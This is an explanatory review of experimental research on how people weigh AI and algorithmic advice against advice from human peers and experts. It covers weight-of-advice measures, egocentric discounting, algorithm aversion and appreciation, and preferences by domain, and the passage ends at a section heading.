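# How people weigh AI advice against human second opinions on major decisions

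## How experiments measure the weight given to advice

Researchers who study advice-taking examine how people combine their own judgement with the opinions of others. Early experiments used human advisors, and many recent ones use an AI system instead. For example, a woman might be thinking of buying a house that she values at $400,000. An AI system reads the listing, the survey and recent sales nearby, values the house at $360,000 and recommends that she offer no more than that. This is probably the most she will ever spend, so she considers asking a human as well, perhaps a surveyor or an aunt who has bought and sold several houses. A patient might likewise consider asking a human after an AI system recommends putting off an operation.

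When a property buyer has valuations from an AI system and a surveyor, researchers can ask how much weight she gives each, what would change that weight, and whether the surveyor's opinion would lead her to correct an error in the AI system's valuation. The evidence comes from what people say they prefer, how they use advice once they have it, and whether their final decisions improve. These measures are easy to confuse. The buyer may say she trusts surveyors more than software and still move her estimate further toward the software's figure. A large move toward either figure helps her only if that figure is closer to the true value than her own estimate.

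### The judge-advisor system

Most measurements of how people use advice come from one experimental procedure, the judge-advisor system, which researchers usually trace to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The "judge" is the person who makes the decision. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The decision-maker first makes an estimate alone, then receives advice, which in most experiments is just a number from one other person. The decision-maker, who has sole control over the final estimate, can then keep the first one, adopt the advice or choose any other number.

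In an experiment reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events. They then answered the same questions again, with their first answer on the screen beside that of an "advisor", which the computer had drawn at random from fifty estimates other people had given in an earlier study. Yaniv paid a small bonus for each final answer with a lower than average error, so the students had a reason to use the advice well. In the sample question, a student has guessed that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and learns that advisor K said 1830.

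Because the first estimate is on record, the experimenter can work out how far the advice moved it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the first estimate is 200, the advice 300 and the final estimate 240, the decision-maker has moved 40 of a possible 100, so the weight is 0.4. The weight is 0 if the decision-maker keeps the first estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice entirely. A student who went from 1905 to 1885 on the Suez question would have given advisor K a weight of 20/75, or 0.27, the same as the average Yaniv found. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the student the correct year.

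The procedure works with either human or AI advisors, so researchers can use it to compare the two on one scale. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies that applied it to AI surged around 2020, mostly with models that output a single label or prediction.

### How much weight would be best

An average of 0.27 sounds low, but whether it is too low depends on how good the advisor is. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived a benchmark for a single advisor. They assume that neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and that the two make their errors independently of each other. The final estimate then contains a share of each person's error. If w is the weight on the advice, the variance of the final error (its average squared size) is

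(1 − w)² × own error variance + w² × advisor's error variance

and this is smallest when

w = own error variance / (own error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the decision-maker and the advisor are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. If the decision-maker's error variance is three times the advisor's, the best weight is 0.75. As long as both know something and neither is perfect, the best weight is never exactly 0 or 1, so even a clearly less accurate advisor should get some weight. Simple averaging doesn't require knowing who is more accurate, and it improves on the decision-maker's own estimate as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the decision-maker's.

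In practice, nobody knows these variances exactly. Bednarik and Schultze worked out that people who greatly overrate their own ability can do worse with a carefully chosen weight than with a plain average, at least when the two parties are about equally good. The independence assumption also matters, because an advisor who repeats the decision-maker's own mistake adds nothing, however accurate that advisor is in general.

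The formula also shows that small departures from the best weight add little error. When the two estimates are equally accurate, a weight of 0.5 cuts the error variance by half, and a constant weight of 0.27 cuts it by 39%. Yaniv found a similar pattern in his data. His students were off by an average of 56.2 years before the advice and 44.8 years after it. Using the true dates, he calculated that the best average weight was 0.44. He also calculated that if every student had given the advice 0.17 more weight on every question, the error would have fallen by only another 3 to 6%. That difference was not statistically significant, so most of the improvement came from hearing a second estimate at all.

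### Egocentric discounting

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 independent datasets from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. Of the features the team could test together, only the description of the advisor independently predicted how far people moved. Age, gender and how individualist the country is did not predict it, although very few participants were children or over 65.

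| How the experiment described the advisor | Average weight | Average weight after a correction for missing studies | Advisor's error variance, relative to one's own, at which the average weight would be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% | 29% | 2.1 times |
| Neutral | 37% | 36% | 1.7 times |
| High quality | 48% | 41% | 1.1 times |

The last column comes from putting the average weights into the benchmark formula. It is only a rough guide, since each average covers many different people and tasks. A neutral advisor in these experiments was typically another participant, about as good as the decision-maker, but people weighted that advisor's advice as if it came from someone much worse than themselves. When the advisor was introduced as an expert, or the advice was an average of many earlier answers, they weighted it as if it came from someone slightly worse than themselves.

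Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own first opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. The true weights people give to advice are probably a little lower than the reported averages. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and experimenters usually score a move away from the advice as 0, which pushes averages up. Bailey and colleagues' statistical model shows a significant difference between low-quality and neutral advisors, but their discussion treats the two as equal. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, suggested that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If the results for low-quality and neutral advisors are close, this may be the reason, since people would then give more weight to the chance that a stranger's advice is bad than to the chance that it is good.

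Why people discount advice is less settled than the fact that they do. One proposal is anchoring, in which people start from their own figure and adjust too little. Yaniv instead argued that people know the reasons for their own view but see only the advisor's conclusion, so their own view seems better supported. His data fit this explanation, since students who knew more history, and so presumably had more reasons to draw on, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for those who knew less. Others attribute discounting to people's belief in their own superiority. All of these explanations can be partly true at once, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) makes this point about some of them.

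Each explanation has run into trouble, though. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) cites experiments in which people discounted advice they received before seeing the task, when they had no first estimate to be anchored to. It also cites discounting in unfamiliar situations, where people have hardly more reasons for their own view than for the advisor's. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018) separates two versions of the reasons account. In the rational version, the decision-maker knows more about the grounds for one of the two opinions and sensibly discounts the other. In the biased version, the decision-maker looks for reasons to support a view already held. The rational version predicts less discounting once people can no longer see the cues behind their first estimate, but Soll and Mannes (2011) did not find this when they tested it in *Judgmental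 aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*. Their participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, yet averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither access to reasons nor egocentric beliefs adequately explains this difference.

Recent work with artificial advisors makes it unlikely that people underweight advice simply because they don't know how accurate the advisor is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots and then see a computer agent's judgement and stated confidence. The seven agents were on average as accurate as the participants, so the reference weight was 0.5. Participants who had to learn each agent's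 accuracy from feedback gave its advice an average weight of 0.36, and those who were shown their own accuracy and the agent's beforehand gave it 0.35.

Discounting advice reduced accuracy most when the advice was best. In the feedback experiment, participants' final accuracy was 12 percentage points below what they could have reached when the agent was more accurate than they were, and 4 points below when it was equally accurate. This pattern follows from the benchmark. Giving advice a weight of 0.37 achieves 93% of the possible reduction in error variance when the advisor is as accurate as the recipient, but only 74% when the advisor's error variance is a third of the recipient's. A house buyer loses very little by discounting an aunt's guess, but could lose a lot of money by discounting an excellent valuation by the same amount.

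### Yes-or-no choices

Many decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to have an operation. Experiments on these choices keep the same order of steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, saw an AI prediction with an explanation, and then answered again. Since people can't move partway from no to yes, researchers measure how often they end up following the advice and whether the advice was correct.

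Over-reliance means following an AI recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right, which is how *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the terms in its review of the field. A stricter scheme, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses, takes the first answer into account and looks only at cases where person and AI disagree at the outset:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
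|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |

The two definitions give different results when the person and the AI system start with the same wrong answer. Under the broad definition, a patient over-relies if they wrongly lean toward surgery, get the same advice from an AI system and go ahead. The strict definition excludes this case because nobody can tell whether the advice affected the patient's choice. Rates of over-reliance are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different definitions. The strict definition also requires a first answer, which a person who opens a chatbot before forming a view does not have.

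The over-reliance rate is not very informative without the under-reliance rate, and vice versa. Suppose an AI system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a reviewer accepts everything it recommends. The reviewer scores 90%, which may well beat working alone, and has no under-reliance at all. But the reviewer also accepts all ten mistakes, which are the cases that matter to someone hoping a second opinion will catch errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* likewise notes that people who simply comply with an accurate system can perform well without relying on it appropriately.

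### What the measures miss

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. When the two are close, a small change can produce a large weight. If the first estimate is 200, the advice 202 and the final estimate 205, the weight is 2.5. Experimenters therefore drop cases where the advice and first estimate are nearly equal, and cut off values below 0 or above 1. These fixes are reasonable, but they discard cases of agreement, which are common when people ask someone else. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015) found that advice close to a person's own opinion could receive zero weight and still raise that person's confidence in the final answer. If the surveyor also says $400,000, the buyer's valuation doesn't change, but she may now be ready to sign.

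Averages also hide how much individual answers vary. In Yaniv's first experiment, the mean of 0.27 came from 450 answers, of which 58% gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less, 20% fell in the middle and 22% gave it about 0.7 or more. Bednarik and Schultze report, from four earlier experiments by other researchers, that people picked one estimate outright in close to half the cases and took a plain average in about a fifth. Himmelstein (2022) therefore models advice-taking in two stages. In this model, people first make a quick choice to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise go on to the more effortful judgement of how far to move.

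Two groups can give advice the same average weight and still differ in accuracy. Say both groups average 0.4 and have advisors who are as accurate as they are. If everyone in the first group moves 40% of the way toward the advice every time, their error variance falls by 48%. If members of the second group adopt the advice in four cases out of ten and ignore it in the other six, without any sense of when it is better than their own estimate, their error variance stays the same because they are only replacing one guess with an equally good one.

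The method of averaging can change which source of advice appears to get the most weight. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 participants to play a city manager and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When the researchers fitted a single weight to all the answers under each label, they got 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the others. When they instead calculated the weight as a ratio for each case and averaged within and then across participants, after the usual exclusions, the city's system had the lowest weight at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert.

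The two measures can rank advisors differently because a fitted weight depends most on the cases where the advice is far from the first estimate. Someone who moves 80 units toward advice 100 units away, and then ignores advice 10 units away, has an average ratio of 0.4 but a fitted weight of 0.79. Neither ranking is reliable evidence about AI and human advisors. The margins of error on the fitted weights were wide, and every participant saw the labels in the same order and on different tasks, so the order or the tasks, rather than the label, could explain any gap.

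Choosing an advisor is different from using the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that a person's preference for one kind of advisor did not predict whether or how that person used the advice. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noted that earlier studies that asked people to pick a forecast had reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of feedback from studies that measured advice-taking. They suspected that the difference in method could be responsible.

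A measure that begins once the advice is on the screen also leaves out the effort of getting it. In ten of Liu and Sinchaisri's rounds, participants could see the personal assistant's recommendation only by typing a code before time ran out. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it in any of these rounds, and three obtained it every time. With the longest code and the shortest time limit, more than half of the attempts failed. A surveyor's fee or a six-week wait for a specialist is a higher barrier than typing a ten-character code.

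People can also learn from advice in ways that their final estimate on a single question does not show. In three experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people who received advice, particularly good advice, made better first estimates on later questions of the same kind.

The largest gap is between the laboratory tasks and major decisions. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2024) notes that participants typically estimate the calories in food, the dates of historical events or the distances between cities. Experimenters can look up the answers to these questions, and a wrong answer has little consequence. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, people received advice through a computer, and in only two did they meet the advisor face to face. The pooled studies also leave out choices between different kinds of option. People may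 weigh advice differently depending on whether a question has a checkable answer. With neutral advisors, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on objective questions and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. But the second group consists of tasks like forecasting stocks and rating service providers, which are still very different from deciding whether to marry or have chemotherapy.

The method fits the parts of a major decision that are numerical estimates, such as the market value of a house or the chance of a complication after surgery. Researchers can check these estimates later, at least across many houses or patients. But whether to buy the house or have the surgery also depends on what the person wants and how much risk they can live with. For that part of the decision, researchers can record that the advice changed the person's mind, but they have no correct answer to use in judging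 whether the change was an improvement.

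## How much weight AI advice gets compared with human advice

Research on this question grew out of two papers with seemingly contradictory titles. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, often bet on a less accurate human instead. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people moved further toward the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Most of the apparent contradiction arises because the two teams put people in different situations and measured different behaviour. Other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not claim.

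### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its mistakes

For decades before 2015, statistical formulas had forecast more accurately than human experts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies on the prediction of health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Psychologists had many anecdotes about experts who refused to use such formulas, but little evidence about when or why people avoid them.

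In the first of the team's five studies, 361 people, most of them young, played business school admissions officers. They read short profiles of real past applicants, covering details such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each person's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model built from the same data made its own predictions. One group practised on 15 applicants and learned the true result each time. A second group saw the model's predictions and the true results for 15 applicants, a third made their own predictions and also saw the model's and the true results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to their own predictions or the model's for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

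The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not make participants significantly less willing to rely on their own predictions.

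Two further studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, replaced the applicants with US states, which people had to rank by number of departing airline passengers. People's forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's, yet seeing the model's results still made them less willing to use it. In the smaller study, however, this effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen both sets of forecasts and that the model's were more accurate.

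Many people still chose the model after seeing it make mistakes. Among participants in the largest study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% bet on it without having seen its results, and 55% bet on it after seeing them.

Part of the explanation is that people expected far too much. Participants who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed six. Those who had seen it perform guessed 15. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, and participants' confidence ratings support this. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one. The guesses about exact rankings fit the argument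 less well, because people who saw their own results also halved their guess about themselves, from 17 states to eight, when the true figure was two.

Participants may also have thought that a human's mistakes were easier to correct. They rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious errors, but humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. These ratings were exploratory, and the team did not test whether such beliefs led anyone to abandon the model.

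In four of the five studies, participants chose between the model and themselves. Only the last study, with 354 people, offered a choice between the model and another person, and there too, people were less likely to choose the model after seeing its mistakes. Across the studies, people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. A house buyer who overrules an AI system's valuation because she trusts her own judgment may simply be discounting advice, as people do with human advisors. That doesn't mean she would give more weight to a surveyor.

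### Adjusting an estimate without feedback

Logg and colleagues mostly used the judge-advisor procedure. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was those participants' average guess. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the advice made the algorithm group's final guesses more accurate. That group's confidence also rose more, by about nine points on a 100-point scale compared with four or five.

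The gap was similar when people predicted how songs would rank in the pop charts, and when they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of them reached through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making. On average, these researchers wrongly predicted that the human advice would get more weight.

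People also favoured the algorithm when they had to choose. When 52 participants could see either an algorithm's estimate or another participant's, 39 asked for the algorithm's. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 paper but gave nobody information about past accuracy. In this version, 88% of people bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and 66% did when it was their own. Choosing the model was sensible, because the instructions described it as a sophisticated model built by experienced transport analysts, while the human was an ordinary participant.

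People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, the human advice came from one participant drawn at random from a pool of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the single person 0.24. Logg and colleagues set the ideal weight at 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the single person, because the average of 314 people's guesses is much more accurate than one guess. Participants fell further short of the ideal for the algorithm (by 0.66) than for the person (by 0.26).

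One experiment included 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals in the United States, who made forecasts at work more often than the public did. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, and did not favour the algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

### How the two findings fit together

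Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose one forecaster for a whole set of forecasts, or for one final forecast, usually after showing them how the forecasters had performed. Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved toward a piece of advice, and gave no feedback on its accuracy. The results agree where the conditions overlap, since Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's 2015 studies who had not seen any results either preferred the model or had no clear preference. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, but less willing after seeing it make mistakes.

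The type of response also matters, because an all-or-nothing bet can turn a small difference in perceived accuracy into a complete rejection of the advice. Someone who thinks a model is slightly less accurate than she is should never bet on it over herself, but if their errors are independent, she should still move her own estimate almost halfway toward the model's.

Logg and colleagues left out feedback because, they argue, many important decisions come without any. A person who hires one candidate or marries one partner never learns how the alternative would have turned out. This is true of many major decisions, but people may already have experience with the AI system from other tasks. A house buyer may never find out whether the system's valuation was right, but if she uses the same system every day, she has probably caught it making mistakes about other things. Neither paper measured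 how far people move toward an algorithm's advice after they have seen the algorithm make mistakes.

### Peers and experts

The human advisors in these experiments were other participants, or averages of them. People facing a major decision often turn to someone with relevant training, and the results look different when the human advisor is an expert. *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods on forecast adjustments* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is an early example, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite as evidence that people give human input more weight than algorithmic input. Like most of the 2019 experiments, it examined how people adjusted their forecasts, so the difference between betting and adjusting cannot explain the opposite result. The human advisors' expertise is a more likely reason.

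Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Promberger and Baron in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues note that it is hard to say whether this was a mistake, because there is no agreed standard for how much weight a single expert should get. If patients have good reason to think the doctor is more accurate, favouring the doctor is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

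*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared a chatbot with both kinds of human advisor on one task. In the main experiment, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 news articles in Japanese. GPT-2, an older language model, had written some of the articles in full and others in part. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (GPT-4) or a fellow student and could revise their answer. They gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.59 and the fellow student's 0.33.

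The difference in weight was much larger than the difference in accuracy. ChatGPT's estimates were off by 27.9 percentage points on average and the fellow students' by 28.1. Both were about as accurate as the advised students' own first estimates, which suggests that either source deserved a weight of roughly 0.5. Students improved by about three points with ChatGPT's advice and by between one and two with a fellow student's. ChatGPT's effect depended heavily on how good its advice was for the particular article. When its advice was poor, ChatGPT was less likely than a fellow student to improve the final answer.

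In 2025 Fu and Hanaki repeated the experiment with 133 other students and added advice from 11 academic linguists. Participants gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.55, ChatGPT's 0.51, and advice from students in earlier sessions 0.32. The difference between the linguists and ChatGPT was statistically significant but small, and participants in the original sessions had given ChatGPT a weight above 0.55. The linguists were the least accurate of the three sources, with an average error of about 31 points. Fu and Hanaki warn against comparing accuracy directly, because the students could earn money for being right and the linguists could not. But the participants did not know about these incentives and gave the most weight to the advice with the most impressive label.

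The city-manager experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri also included a human expert, but its results are too imprecise to rank the sources. The 95% confidence intervals for the fitted weights overlap heavily, running from 0.42 to 0.79 for the city's own AI system, 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI assistant and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert. Each weight is based on only two rounds per participant. The researchers also wrote the advice beforehand, so no live AI system or real expert took part.

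The table below compares the average weight of advice in these experiments. Participants gave the AI or algorithm more weight than the human in every comparison with peers, and slightly less in both comparisons with experts.

| Experiment | Human advisor | Identical advice from both sources? | Weight on AI or algorithm | Weight on human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, body weight | Average of earlier participants | Yes | 0.45 | 0.30 |
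| Same team, song charts | Average of earlier participants | Yes | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Same team, dating | Average of earlier participants | Yes | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Same team, body weight again | One other participant | Yes | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 | Fellow students | No | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Same team, 2025 | Students from earlier sessions | No | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Same team, 2025 | Academic linguists | No | 0.51 | 0.55 |
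| Liu and Sinchaisri | Human expert | No, and the tasks differed | 0.38 (city's system), 0.41 (personal assistant) | 0.44 |

Other work supports the pattern for experts more clearly than the pattern for peers. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2022 study by Larkin and colleagues on medicine and finance, in which people changed their decisions more in response to human experts than to AI. They also cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which people estimating numbers did not systematically rely more on AI than on peers.

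Liu and Sinchaisri also tested what happens when people see two AI recommendations at once. Participants put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the city's system and 0.28 on the personal assistant. The two recommendations together received 0.65, the same weight the city's system received when it was the only advisor. Adding the second AI recommendation seems to have reduced the weight on the city's system but not on participants' own forecasts, although the tasks were different and the estimates are rough. Participants never saw an AI recommendation and a human expert's recommendation for the same forecast.

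### What experiments with labels can show

A patient may follow a doctor rather than an AI system because of who gave the advice or because of what the advice was. In labeling experiments, researchers separate these reasons by giving everyone the same advice and randomly assigning participants to read that it came from either an AI system or a person. If the groups respond differently and chance is unlikely to explain it, the cause must be what people believe about the source.

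Chance can still skew results when groups are small. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022) gave 154 people word puzzles. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the consensus guess of other people. The algorithm group changed 31% of its answers after the advice, compared with 18% in the other group. The algorithm group finished with 67% of its answers correct, compared with 80% in the other group, and Bogert and colleagues concluded that people using algorithmic advice were less likely to find the solution.

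The gap in accuracy may instead reflect a difference that existed before either group saw any advice. The counts in the paper imply that the algorithm group had initially solved only about 59% of the puzzles, while the other group had solved about 73%. Both groups then improved by a similar amount, roughly eight and seven percentage points. The algorithm group also had more wrong answers to change, which explains some of the extra switching. The label probably had some effect too, because the difference in switching remained in a statistical model that controlled for whether the first answer was right. But that effect was probably smaller than the gap between 31% and 18% suggests.

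The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion. In a 2022 experiment, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave members of the public identical advice on four tasks, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. According to Fu and Hanaki, people were more likely to respond to the advice at all when it carried the AI label. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, reanalysed the data by plotting people's beliefs before and after the advice. They found similar changes under both labels, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive. Both findings could be right if the AI label leads a few more people to respond without changing the average shift in belief very much.

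Comparing real human and AI advisors is different from comparing labels on the same advice, because real advisors give different answers. In their own experiment, Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and then showed them an AI system's judgement. The participants' first judgements matched the AI system's in 62.5% of cases, so a participant acting as the advisor would often have given different advice. To keep the advice identical, a researcher has to mislead people about its source, use advice that can truthfully be attributed to either a human or an AI system, or select human advisors who agree with the AI system. Kovach and colleagues point out that humans selected in this way are not typical human advisors.

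The house buyer would pay a surveyor mainly because the surveyor might give different advice from the AI system, for example after visiting the house and finding damp that the listing does not mention. If the surveyor and the AI system always give the same figure in an experiment, it can show how much the word "surveyor" influences her, but not how much she would gain by hiring one.

Experiments with real advice, such as Fu and Hanaki's, include these differences and show what happens when people consult a source, but they make the cause of any gap harder to identify. The students in that study may have moved further toward ChatGPT because of its name, or because its answers looked more plausible on particular articles. Experiments with labels are useful for finding out what people assume about a source.

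### What people say about AI and what they do with its advice

Much of the research on attitudes to AI measures something other than the weight people give its advice, such as how competent an AI system seems, how comfortable people feel about it or whether they would use it. In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela combined 440 results of this broad kind, covering what consumers thought, felt and did in response to AI. The results came from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants.

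On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.21). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person responding to the alternative about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. In the body-weight experiment by Logg and colleagues, the effect was twice as large and favoured the algorithm (d = 0.42).

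Aversion to AI also faded over the years, especially in judgements of its competence and performance, and was close to zero in the most recent studies. It was strongest toward robots and other physical AI, and weaker toward AI assistants and plain algorithms. People responded more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it, since the effects were smaller in studies closer to real conditions. An average that includes many artificial studies therefore probably overstates how averse people are in daily life. The decline over time is harder to interpret, because the AI systems and tasks studied may have changed along with people's attitudes.

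*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI, based on 287 results from more than 119,000 people. The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker support than if they drew on separate evidence. Li and colleagues' measure of acceptance also combines favourable beliefs and feelings with the decision to use AI. They list a third review, in which Qin and colleagues pooled 442 results on whether people prefer AI or humans and tried to explain why the findings conflict.

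Within a single experiment, people's choices can differ from their opinions. Dietvorst and colleagues found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Himmelstein and Budescu found that people's choice of advisor can also differ from how they use the advice. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, three quarters of people chose to hear from the algorithm, and they gave its advice a weight of 0.52. The rest chose another participant and gave that person's advice a weight of 0.41. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 13 people were in the second group. On average, both groups used the advice they chose without following it completely.

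An overall average near zero can also hide opposite preferences. If people favour AI over another layperson but a specialist over AI, a review that combines the two comparisons may find almost no difference. That average would poorly predict what the house buyer does when an AI system disagrees with her aunt or with a surveyor.

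## What raises or lowers the weight given to AI advice

An average over very different tasks is a poor guide to any single decision, so researchers have tried to work out when people favour AI and when they favour a human. The best-supported general answer is the Capability-Personalization Framework, which Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tested against 163 earlier studies. According to the framework, people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

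### Capability and personal treatment

The team pooled 442 results from 82,078 participants, covering 93 contexts according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). For each study, coders rather than participants judged how capable AI seemed in that context and how much the task needed a personal approach, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

People modestly favoured AI in contexts where it seemed more capable than humans and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). In all other contexts combined, they favoured humans, by a larger margin (d = −0.50). Assuming normally distributed responses, a person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to a human about 58% of the time in the first group of contexts and 36% in the second.

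In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the team reports each combination separately. The figures below leave out eight outliers.

| AI seems more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average preference for AI (d) | Range expected to hold 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
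| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Contexts that failed both conditions did no worse than contexts that failed one, as the framework implies. The ranges are wide, though, so even in the favourable group, a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans.

"Personal" here is narrower than "emotional". The pattern disappeared when the team sorted contexts by how emotional they were instead of by the need for personal treatment. Where AI seemed capable, people showed no clear preference, whether the context was emotional or not. Jackson Lu, one of the team, suggests in MIT's account that people want others to see them as unique and expect AI to treat them by rote.

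Stated preferences fit this account. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average rating was 63. People leaned toward AI only for technology and software (46), and most strongly toward humans for dating and relationships.

Still, the framework describes where people avoid AI better than it explains why. A coder who considers AI poor at some task may share the attitude that led participants to reject it. The newest articles in the pool date from 2022, so few if any participants had used the kind of chatbot people consult today, and beliefs about what AI can do have probably shifted since. Lu says the two beliefs capture much of what shapes people's preferences, but does not claim they are the only ones that matter.

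Qin and colleagues also compared other features of the studies and found that people responded more favourably to physical robots than to algorithms. *Not all AI is created equal* reported the reverse, with aversion strongest toward physical AI, so the effect of physical form is far from settled. Responses were also more favourable in studies where each participant saw only AI or only a human. They were more favourable in countries with low unemployment, and less so in countries where more people had degrees or used the internet. Lu's explanation for the unemployment result is that people who fear for their jobs are less likely to welcome AI, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways.

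The team also found that people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes another meta-analysis with a similar pattern. People rated an AI system's health plan as highly as a human's when they only had to evaluate it, but they were more likely to adopt a plan that a human had recommended. On this evidence, a patient might praise an AI system's advice but hesitate to act on it.

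### A sales forecast and a cancer treatment

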